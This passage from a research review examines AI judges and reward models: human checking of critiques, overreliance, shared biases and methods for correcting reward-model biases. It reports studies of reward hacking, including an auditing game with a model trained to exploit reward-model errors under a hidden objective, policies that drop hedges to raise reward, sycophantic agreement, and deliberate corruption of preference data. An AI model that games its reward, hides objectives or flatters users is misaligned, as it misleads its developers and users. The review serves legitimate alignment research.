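These percentages pool the counts for both kinds of task. The paper's own summary is slightly more favourable, reporting that the strongest judge had the right location in about 88 per cent of its critiques and the right reason in about 65 per cent. By either count, many critiques point to a real error but explain it badly. Of the 844 critiques with the right location, 289 (about a third) gave a poor reason. A developer who checked only whether the judge had found an error would count these as successes, then try to fix the wrong thing.

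The data scientists reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged, so the percentages don't measure how many errors the judges missed. Qwen3 looks slightly more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, but it raised far fewer critiques, and only 148 of them were fully correct, compared with 250 for GPT-OSS-120B. The reviewers saw how each task ended, while the judges saw only what had happened so far, so some flags that look wrong in hindsight may have been reasonable at the time.

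Counsel measures AI judges against human decisions, which it treats as correct, so it can't show how well people check the judges. The three reviewers agreed well on the tasks they all examined, scoring 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. EduPanel had known errors to compare with, so its figure of 44 per cent is better evidence of how well people check, although it comes from only 26 errors in 12 videos.

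Reviewing every critique also takes time. The data scientists needed 20 to 30 minutes for each task, even though the judges had already marked the steps to look at. Developers with thousands of examples therefore have to choose which ones to read. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) tested a tool for making this choice in *ExCritique*. The tool plots automatic quality scores for a model's explanations of its answers about images, and lets the user filter the examples and open the evidence behind each score.

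Sixteen people who develop or evaluate models used ExCritique for ten minutes and a spreadsheet-style display of the same information for another ten. They flagged an average of 2.44 possible problems when using ExCritique and 1.69 when using the other display. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.04 to 1.47, so the advantage could be tiny. Nobody checked whether the flagged problems were real, and those flagged with each display include complaints about the explanations and scores.

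Some of the complaints were well founded. One score measures whether an explanation supports the model's answer after the answer's words are hidden. For a question about the colour of a shirt, that removed the colours and left almost nothing to evaluate. Both displays contained the same explanations, so the experiment shows that being able to search them may help, but not whether the explanations themselves helped.

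### Accepting what the AI says

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measured it as the share of faulty AI drafts that participants accepted, and underreliance as needless doubt about sound ones. Researchers have to report both, because a participant who rejected every draft would show no overreliance.

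People overrely on AI even when it gives no explanation. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They call accepting a wrong figure undercorrection (U) and rejecting a right one overcorrection (O). They scored seven figures per person, four wrong and three right, so

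$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{4(1 - U) + 3(1 - O)}{7}$$

Participants caught 82 per cent of slips such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of errors that used the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions.

Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than the other participants, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent. There was no difference in accuracy in a fuller statistical model. A team that wanted to catch errors might still prefer not to require corrections.

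A cash bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Neither did making the first three figures all right or all wrong. Attitudes to AI were more closely linked to accuracy. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. This is a correlation, and more than half of the participants had not taken the survey.

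An explanation can reduce or increase overreliance, depending on whether it helps the reader check the claim or only makes the claim more convincing. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people who fact-checked sentences written by Gemini. Their AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Across ten experiments, the researchers varied how much of this people saw.

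The researchers first looked for sentences that people could judge more accurately than the AI. Overall, the AI judged 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences correctly, against 80.6 per cent for the majority vote of several unaided people. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5 per cent and people on 71.3 per cent. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

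Showing people the search results and quotations raised it further, to 91.3 per cent. This improved their ratings when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. Readers can check quotations for themselves, but they may accept a verdict with a fluent argument without checking it. Quotations can also mislead if the AI leaves out the ones that contradict it, but this doesn't seem to have cancelled the benefit here.

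### When a wrong critique is worse than none

Accepting a wrong critique doesn't make someone less accurate if they would have made the same mistake alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), for example, people saw an AI's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher than that of people who had no help. When it was wrong, they adopted its wrong answer more than half the time. This overreliance did not measurably lower their accuracy, which was 5.3 points higher than without help, a difference small enough to be chance.

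Whether help is worthwhile overall depends on three quantities. Let q be the share of cases in which the critique is right, G the gain in people's accuracy in those cases, and L the loss in accuracy when the critique is wrong. The average change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = qG - (1 - q)L$$

If a critique is right whenever the AI's verdict is right, then the share of right critiques, q, is 0.605 on the 280 sentences from the fact-checking study. Showing people the critiques then raises their accuracy as long as the average loss from a wrong critique, L, is less than about 1.5 times the average gain from a right one, G. If 90 per cent of critiques were right, L could be nine times G before the gains and losses cancelled out.

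A convincing wrong critique does the most damage when readers would have been right without it and can't easily refute it. Suppose 90 per cent of readers would accept answer A, which says that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains because the air pressure is lower. A critic then writes that the real cause is the cold mountain air. If a third of those readers believe the critic, only 60 per cent of all readers still judge A correctly. A false critique of the Denver figure would do less harm to a reader who had no idea of the right temperature, and none to someone who looked it up.

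The balance can also change over time. Jain and colleagues found that as people got better at checking facts, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the versions with verdicts became harmful. Based on the formula, this may be because a person who would usually get the answer right alone has less to gain from a correct critique and more to lose from a wrong one. A company that tests its tool on new staff could therefore overestimate how much it helps experienced staff.

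One remedy that Jain and colleagues cite from earlier research is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice, as the experts in EduPanel did. Another is to have the AI answer smaller questions without giving an overall verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tried a version of this by having people answer parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. This reduced the risk of overreliance, but when the AI was right, their accuracy was 25.1 points lower than that of people who saw its two answers and, by subtraction, about 8 points lower than with no help.

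### When people and judges make the same mistakes

People can review an AI judge well only if they don't make the same errors. In the fact-checking study, people did better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure of, so their errors differed enough to be useful. The emissions study is less encouraging. Beck and colleagues planted errors modelled on mistakes that language models had made in the same task, and people missed most of the planted errors that depended on the rules.

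Shared errors also make agreement misleading. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse this for preference labels. Suppose one reviewer after another checks whether a label is right. Let a be the chance that a reviewer approves a right label and b the chance that they approve a wrong one. If reviewers err independently, then after n approvals

$$\text{odds that the label is right} = \text{initial odds} \times \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^n$$

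In an invented example, a label starts with a 60 per cent chance of being right. The chance of approval is 0.8 if the label is right (a) and 0.3 if it is wrong (b). One approval raises the label's chance of being right to 80 per cent, two independent approvals raise it to 91 per cent, and three raise it to 97 per cent.

Now suppose the label prefers B to A, and every reviewer, human or AI, favours long answers, so they would approve this label 80 per cent of the time whether it was right or wrong. Then a and b are equal, each approval multiplies the odds by 1, and the chance that the label is right stays at 60 per cent however many reviewers agree. Yang and colleagues prove that a developer who wrongly assumes the reviewers are independent can become almost certain that a wrong label is right. They find that a fresh label can sometimes settle the matter when more approvals of the old one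 can't. Their argument is mathematical, supported by simulations, and doesn't show how often people and AI judges share a bias in practice.

Showing people the judge's output can create shared errors, because people who have seen the same score tend to agree more whether or not it is right. After the experts in EduPanel saw the judge's scores, agreement among them rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues count this as evidence that the judge helped, because agreement doesn't depend on anyone's idea of the right score, but seeing the same scores could have raised agreement even if those scores were wrong. Beck and colleagues give the same warning about studies that use agreement to measure the quality of AI-assisted labels.

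The safest arrangement for a developer is to have some people judge responses without seeing the AI's verdict, even if most reviewers see it. Their labels will be noisier, but they provide a check that the judge has not influenced. The labels would still reflect any bias that people and the judge already shared, so a factual claim like the Denver figure also needs to be checked against an outside reference.

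### Finding the training error

The closest thing to a test of whether explanations help people find errors is an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, without telling them how it had been trained or what its hidden objective was. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all identified the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to draw out the behaviour. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not identify the objective.

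The game shows that people can trace a planted fault to its source, at least with enough access. It doesn't show which kind of access mattered, because the fourth team lacked both the internals and the data. Four teams are also too few to compare methods. The teams searched for faults in a policy, whereas a team examining an AI judge could work from the judge's verdicts and rationales. The game didn't test whether rationales help.

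Other evidence comes from single cases. In one, a reader started from a feature that researchers had published and traced a reward model's low scores for responses with web links to lopsided human labels, a real training error. This is encouraging, but nobody counted how many other features people investigated without finding anything.

Critiques that help people find faults in responses may not help them find training errors. A critique such as "the boiling point in Denver is wrong" helps with one answer. To find the training error, someone has to notice that the judge overlooks wrong figures in many answers, rule out other explanations such as a preference for length, and find the instruction or labels responsible. An unfaithful rationale could mislead them from the start, even if every fault it mentions is real.

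### A direct test

A researcher could test whether explanations help people find training errors by planting the errors. They would build a set of AI judges and reward models and plant a different fault in each, except for some left without one to measure how often people report a problem that isn't there. One judge's instructions might contain a sentence that rewards detail, and one reward model might be trained on data in which 5 per cent of the labels had been flipped to favour offers of help.

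The participants would be people who train or evaluate models for a living. Each would get two hours with a system, its training pairs and the judge's instructions, and the researcher would assign them at random to one of four conditions:

- *No explanations*: they see only the responses and verdicts.
- *The judge's rationales*: they also see the reasons that the judge gave.
- *Outsider's rationales*: they see reasons written by another model that knows the verdict but has no access to the judge.
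- *Tested explanations*: they see only reasons that passed a rewriting test with a placebo edit.

The outsider's rationales are the important control because they would be as fluent and plausible as the judge's own but could contain no information about how the judge reached its verdict. If people found errors equally well with either set, the judge's rationales would be helping only by drawing attention to features of the responses.

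At the end, participants would name the fault, say whether it lay in the instructions or the labels, and list the pairs they would change, or say that they had found nothing wrong. Graders who didn't know which condition each participant was in would compare these answers with the record of planted faults. The researcher could report how often people found the right cause, how many of the bad labels they listed, how many good ones they listed by mistake, and how often they reported a fault when none had been planted.

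The study would have to be much larger than the auditing game. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 30 to 50 per cent in the share of people who find the fault, a researcher would need about 93 people in each of the two conditions. The researcher would need fewer people if each person examined several systems, with a different condition each time, but would then have to randomise the order of the conditions, because practice can change how much the explanations help.

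A further condition could measure the harm from convincing but wrong explanations. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), researchers had language models spoil good critiques of video captions one property at a time, so that a critique was inaccurate, was incomplete or gave no guidance on how to fix the problem. A researcher could similarly give some participants explanations that blamed length when the planted fault concerned offers of help. If fewer of them found the fault than in the group with no explanations, the difference would measure the harm.

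Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and this may have been true in the tests of influence functions. The researcher could therefore add real reward models whose faults someone had already traced and confirmed by retraining. Few such models would be available, because confirming a cause means correcting it and checking that the behaviour goes away.

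## Using explanations to correct the judge, its data and the trained model

If a developer confirms, with rewriting tests and placebo edits, that the judge in the boiling-water example rewards compliments and offers of help, they can repair the labels it has already produced, change the judge, or train the policy to stop writing such phrases. Researchers have tried each of these, mostly on reward models trained on human labels, and benchmark scores often rose. It is harder to tell how much the explanations contributed, because training on more data may also improve a model.

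### Repairing the labels

Relabelling is the simplest correction. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena's voters often preferred a response that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. They flipped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the edited votes. They then tested the model on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

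Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9 per cent with the original votes to 46.2 per cent with 1,000 votes flipped. The original accuracy was so far below chance that the model must have learned to prefer unsafe responses. Accuracy on the other subjects, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

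A small number of labels can therefore do a lot of damage, and reversing them can undo much of it. But the experiment doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder was the best way to find them. A developer could have searched the losing responses for phrases such as "I can't help with that", or asked an AI judge which winners were unsafe, and flipped 1,000 of those labels. Flipping labels by rule also reverses some that were right, for example where a model had refused a harmless request and the voter objected.

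LMArena also uses these votes to rank chatbots on its public leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the flipped labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

Some unusual preferences are matters of taste rather than mistakes. Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset, for example, disagreed most about whether answers should use paragraphs or lists. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate weight for that one feature, which improved predictions of their choices by up to 1.1 per cent after 16 conversations.

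A developer who doesn't trust a label can also delete the pair. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained two small reward models on about 102,000 pairs from public safety datasets, and then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's activations. For each feature they computed

$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

where h⁺ is the feature's total activation over all the preferred responses, h⁻ is its total over the rejected ones, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. If a feature's totals are 300 and 100 and C is 100, s is 200/500, or 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative values for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating. They then ranked the pairs by how much more safety the preferred response showed than the rejected one, according to these features, and removed the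 lowest-ranked.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench after they removed 4 per cent of the pairs and trained new models on the rest.

| Pairs removed | Safety, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 1B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| 4%, at random | 93.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 92.7 |
| 4%, chosen by the reward model's own scores | 92.8 | 94.5 | 88.8 | 91.9 |
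| 4%, chosen by safety features | 94.2 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 90.9 |

Random removal is a good control because it shows what deleting the same amount of data does by itself. The row based on the reward model's scores is a better one because it tests whether the features add anything to those scores, which they seem to do on safety.

The researchers found that removing 4 per cent worked best only after trying five amounts on the same test. Averaged over all five, the advantage over random removal is 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger. The results may also be noisier than they look, because two of the paper's tables give different safety scores, 93.38 and 92.86, for the smaller model with 8 per cent removed. Nobody checked by hand whether the deleted pairs had wrong labels.

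Shi and colleagues also used their ranking to choose a small part of the data to corrupt. Safety accuracy then dropped sharply while chat accuracy held steady, which supports the claim that the ranking finds the pairs that matter for safety. The result also means developers need to control who can edit preference data, since a test of general quality might not reveal the damage.

### Retraining the judge on counterexamples

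If a reward model has learned to like friendly phrases, a developer can show it pairs in which the friendly response is plainly worse. He and colleagues built such pairs from the reasons that their trained explainer proposed:

1. From the reasons that passed the rewriting test, they kept those for pairs on which the reward model had disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 merged these into a short list of suspected biases.
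2. For each bias, they took 500 ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o add the biased behaviour to the losing response without improving its substance.
3. In a separate call, GPT-4o checked that the winner was still better and that only the loser showed the behaviour.
4. They fine-tuned the reward model on the pairs that passed, mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs.

Most candidates failed. For RM-Mistral-7B, six suspected biases produced 3,000 pairs, and 775 survived the check and a limit on length.

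He and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data, with no counterexamples. They tested all versions on RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench, two benchmarks that measure resistance to irrelevant features. The last column is the difference between the two fine-tuned versions.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With counterexamples | Gain from targeting |
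|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 3.1 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 | 5.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 2.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 | 4.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 0.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 0.3 |

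FsfairX gained 7.6 points on RewardHackBench, but the control, which used ordinary data alone, produced 4.6 of those points. Targeting with explanations therefore accounts for 3.1 points, or about 40 per cent of the gain. On JudgeBiasBench, targeting accounts for a much larger share, 5.3 of 7.8 points. RM-Mistral-7B shows the same pattern, with targeting accounting for 2.5 of 8.5 points on RewardHackBench and 4.4 of 5.5 on JudgeBiasBench. For Skywork, which started with the highest scores, targeting added less than half a point on either benchmark.

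He and colleagues report these scores without margins of error. The percentages for RewardHackBench's five categories fit a test of 967 items, so targeting gained about 30 items for FsfairX, 24 for RM-Mistral-7B and 4 for Skywork. Skywork's gain is too small to prove anything. Whether a gain of 30 items could be luck depends on how often the two fine-tuned versions disagreed. If they gave different answers on 100 items and the targeted version was right on 65 of them, the gain is almost certainly real. If they differed on 400 and the targeted version was right on 215, chance could easily explain the gain.

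Most of the improvement from training on ordinary pairs was unrelated to the suspected biases. RM-Mistral-7B rose from 47 to 69 per cent in RewardHackBench's category of off-topic responses, which accounted for 50 of the 58 items it gained from this training. The ordinary pairs also made all three models worse at resisting sycophantic responses. Adding counterexamples more than reversed this decline in FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, but Skywork finished at 77.1 per cent in the sycophancy category, below its original 79.5.

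General ability changed little. On JudgeBench, FsfairX rose from 58.6 to 60.3, while RM-Mistral-7B fell from 63.5 to 62.2 and Skywork from 70.7 to 70.3.

The control rules out the amount of data as the whole explanation. But unlike the ordinary pairs, the targeted pairs contained text that GPT-4o had rewritten, which could also explain the result. A third version could use the same number of rewritten pairs, with biases from a ready-made list such as length, flattery and confident wording. If it did as well, a developer could skip the explainer.

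The counterexamples may also teach the reward model to penalise the suspect behaviour rather than ignore it, because the behaviour appears only in the losing response. One of RM-Mistral-7B's six suspected biases was towards uncertainty expressed in numbers, as in "with roughly 80–90% confidence". Such phrases can be honest as well as padding, and a model that has seen them only in losing responses might start to favour overconfident answers. Adding pairs in which the better response has the behaviour, or both responses do, would reduce this risk.

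### Changing the judge's activations

A developer can also leave the reward model's weights alone and edit its activations each time it scores a response. Fein and colleagues did this for length by collecting correct answers to school maths problems in two versions, one averaging 171 words and the other 477. They averaged the final-layer activations for each version and took the difference, which gives a direction p that represents length. Scaled to length 1, it can be removed from any new activation h:

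$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The term p · h measures the activation's component in the length direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. With α = 1, two responses whose activations differ only in that direction get the same score.

Removing the direction cut the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 in DeBERTa, an older reward model that favoured long responses. Several newer models instead preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones. Their developers had selected training data to remove the old preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. Removing the direction reduced the preference for short answers too.

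Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five reward models fell from 70.1 per cent before any edit to 69.3 per cent after the length edit. Fein and colleagues call this loss acceptable because they had set a limit of 5 points. That limit is generous, since 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard, but the measured losses were much smaller.

The best strength for removing the confidence directions varies between models. In one test, the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct and incorrect answers and measured how strongly the label the reward model scored highest correlated with whether the model could answer the question. Removing the directions at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At half strength, the second model's correlation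 stayed at 0.35.

The method did not work on some biases. In 24 to 63 per cent of cases, all five models preferred a wrong answer because the user had suggested it, even on questions they got right without the suggestion. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the models agree less with users who were right. A developer in that position knows what is wrong with the reward model but has no simple way to fix it.

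In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons in reward models. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they found the neurons whose activations rose or fell most consistently with each of five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Whenever the reward model scores a new response, they replace those neurons' activations with their median values, so the activations no longer vary with features such as length. They edited 1.7 per cent of the neurons in a small reward model called GRM and 0.085 per cent in FsfairX.

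They also trained policies, so theirs is one of the more complete tests of a correction. The edited reward models scored five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a preference pair, so these policies learned from AI feedback. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policies' answers with its own on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The table gives the benchmark's length-adjusted win rates, with unadjusted rates in brackets.

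| Policy and reward model | No correction | Length penalty | Neuron edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 37.5 (47.5) | 44.5 (40.2) | 41.9 (50.1) |
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 37.8 (49.7) | 44.0 (46.9) | 39.5 (51.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 58.8 (57.2) | 61.5 (50.0) | 59.2 (56.6) |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 55.3 (58.6) | 61.0 (54.6) | 57.8 (60.5) |

The neuron edit raised the adjusted rate in all four cases and the unadjusted rate in three. A simple length penalty did better on the adjusted rate and worse on the unadjusted one, so the choice depends on which measure the developer trusts. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 Turbo may have biases of its own. In three of the four cases, the edited reward model also produced a policy that scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, but by no more than one point.

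To show that these particular neurons mattered, the researchers would need a control, such as setting an equal number of randomly chosen neurons to their medians.

### Training the policy on critiques

A policy that has already learned to pad its answers needs further training of its own. The usual method gives it only a score, and a score can leave it with nothing to learn from. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

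$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy answers the question about Denver eight times, and each time it says 90 °C and gets a reward of 0. Every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't show how to improve the answer. If a critique says the figure should be about 95 °C, the policy can write a corrected answer, and the developer can train on it.

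The same directness makes mistakes more harmful. A wrong critique can put a new falsehood into the training target, whereas a wrong score nudges the policy towards an answer it had already produced. If the critic attributes the low boiling point to cold mountain air, the policy will learn that explanation along with the rest of the revision.

Whether critiques beat scores depends on what each method receives. A fair comparison would use the same prompts, judge and amount of computation, and give one policy only the judge's scores and another both scores and critiques. It would also include a policy that revises its answers without critiques. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiment, large models did about as well revising without critiques as with them, but the experiment measured only harmlessness. Factual errors are different, because the policy may be unable to identify the wrong figure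 unless something points it out.

In another version, the policy could receive critiques written for other answers to the same prompt. If these mismatched critiques worked as well as the real ones, the policy would be benefiting from general advice, such as a reminder to check figures, rather than from the explanation of its own mistake.

### When one bias takes the place of another

Corrections that reduce the intended bias can still make the policy worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and a strong reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

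$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}$$

They trained four policies at each of three penalties, λ = 0, 4 and 8. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policies' average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while their accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

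Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. In their account, reward models tend to favor confident wording, and hedges add length. When training penalizes length, the policy drops its hedges, which both shortens the response and raises the reward model's score.

The policies trained with λ = 0 kept the original model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. A policy trained to be brief may also skip the reasoning that leads it to the right answer, which would lower accuracy even if the reward model did not reward confidence. Repeating the experiment with a reward model modified to no longer reward confidence would help separate the two explanations. Lamparth and colleagues also set λ by hand and tested one policy and one reward model.

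The wider argument is that no test on a fixed set of responses can detect this kind of failure. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a reward r is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

so the result depends on the reference model as well as the reward. In an invented example with β = 1, there are three ways to answer a hard question. A long answer with hedges scores 2.0, a short confident one 1.8 and a short hedged one 1.0. A length penalty then takes 1.0 off the long answer.

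| Reference model | Share of confident answers before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all three kinds equally | 37% | 53% |
| Uses only the two hedged kinds, equally | 0% | 0% |

The penalty shortens both policies' answers, but only the first policy becomes more confident. Any benchmark that scores the reward model on stored responses would give the same result in both rows, because the reward model is the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases in which every such measurement agrees, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response, and yet the trained policies end up with different outcomes. The possible outcomes are:

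| True quality of the policy's answers | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Improvement with a hidden cost |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

They prove in their second theorem that a tester with a measure of true quality and a list of biases to watch can tell these outcomes apart by measuring the answers of the policies trained before and after the correction. The proof is short because the table defines the outcomes by exactly those measurements. In practice, nobody has a perfect measure of quality, and the tester will miss any bias that isn't on the list.

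Real biases are correlated in ways that make substitution plausible. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty would therefore favour siding with the user in these cases, although it did not measurably increase sycophancy in the training experiment.

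A correction can also change a policy without changing any ranking. Doubling every score leaves the higher-scoring response in every pair unchanged, but by the formula above it affects the policy in the same way as halving β, so the policy moves further from its reference model. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the size of the scores before and after a correction.

They also retested two published length corrections on five reward models. One estimates how score varies with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On the AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the correction left the four newer reward models favouring shorter answers. Three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction. The other correction,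 the direction-removal method of Fein and colleagues, improved the chosen answers for four of the five models and failed for one. The two papers share several authors, so this test was not independent.

### Four checks for a correction

These results suggest that a developer should check four things before trusting a correction. The developer needs a control that receives the same amount of data or editing without the explanation, because ordinary pairs produced more than half of FsfairX's gain on RewardHackBench. The developer should also measure biases that the correction didn't target, since the length penalty caused harm through confidence, and check that general ability hasn't declined. The last check is to train a policy with the corrected judge and examine the policy's responses, because they will differ from those in the benchmark.

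| Correction | Matched control | Untargeted biases measured | General ability held | Policy trained and examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping labels, Movva and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Removing pairs, Shi and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, on chat questions | No |
| Counterexamples, He and colleagues | Yes for the amount of data, no for the rewriting | Partly, through benchmark categories | Mostly, with small losses in two of three models | No |
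| Removing directions, Fein and colleagues | No | No | Yes, within a wide limit | No, but they tested the choice among 64 answers |
| Editing neurons, Shinoda and colleagues | No, only rival corrections | No, they counted only the five targeted features | Yes | Yes |
| Length penalty, Lamparth and colleagues | Yes, λ = 0 | Yes, confidence and sycophancy | No, factual accuracy fell | Yes |

Of the six corrections, only the length penalty went through all four checks, and it failed. The other five would not necessarily fail too, since the penalty was crude and its testers were looking for side effects, but they have not yet been given the test that revealed its failure. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish success. Twelve measured an improvement in the policy but not the effect on other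 biases. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though in two of them the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method.

Some checks take much less work than others, so a developer can run those first. Having the corrected judge score 64 answers from an existing policy and picking the highest-scored one shows fairly quickly what the judge would reward, without any training. Lamparth and colleagues advise doing this, or a short training run, with at least two different policies, and tracking the answers' length, confidence and sycophancy each time.

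### Whether a successful correction proves the explanation

A policy can improve after an edit meant to remove a bias even if the bias remains, so the improvement doesn't prove that the bias was the problem. In the neuron experiment, the longer response won in 63.2 per cent of the pairs that FsfairX labelled before the edit and 63.4 per cent after it. The preferences for more paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text also rose slightly, and only the preference for words shared with the prompt fell. Yet both policies trained on the new labels had higher win rates. A weaker preference for the targeted features as a whole can't explain the improvement, because the labels show no such weakening.

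Shinoda and colleagues suggest that they edited too few of FsfairX's neurons to change its labels much. This would explain why the biases remained, but not why the policies improved. The edit may have helped in some other way, or the improvement may come from variation between training runs. Their explanation fits the GRM results better. After GRM was edited, the response with more exclamation marks won 61.9 per cent of the time, down from 67.6, and the policy's answers became slightly shorter.

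An unfaithful explanation can also lead to a good correction by accident. Suppose the boiling-water judge rewards only length, but the developer believes it rewards offers of help and relabels the pairs in which a response with an offer won. Those responses also tend to be longer, so the new labels will weaken the preference for length, and the judge will improve. A faithful explanation can still lead to a failed correction. This may have happened with sycophancy, where the preference for agreement was real but removing it also did harm.

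A successful correction is weaker evidence that the judge's explanation is faithful if the correction was likely to work anyway. In an invented example, a correction works 80 per cent of the time when the explanation is faithful and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't, because extra training tends to help. A success then multiplies the odds that the explanation is faithful by 0.8/0.6, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to only 57 per cent. Suppose the developer instead counts only a gain over a matched control as a success, and a faithful explanation still produces one 80 per cent of the time but an unfaithful one does so just 20 per cent of the time. A success then raises the probability from 50 to 80 per cent. The control therefore helps the developer assess the explanation as well as the correction.

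Swapping the explanations between models would be a strong control. He and colleagues found a separate list of suspected biases for each reward model, so they could have corrected FsfairX with RM-Mistral-7B's list and RM-Mistral-7B with FsfairX's. If each model improved just as much with the other's list, either the lists would describe faults that reward models share or the counterexamples would work for some unrelated reason. Greater improvement with each model's own list would be evidence that the explanations had identified something specific to that model.

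The developer can also repeat the rewriting test after the correction. In the boiling-water example, adding the friendly phrases raised A's score by 0.6, lengthening the explanation raised it by 0.3, and a placebo edit raised it by 0.2. If the correction worked, the friendly phrases should now raise the score by about 0.2, the same as the placebo, while the longer explanation still raises it by 0.3. If all three effects have halved, the correction has only shrunk the differences between scores, and friendly phrases still have as large an effect as before relative to the other edits.
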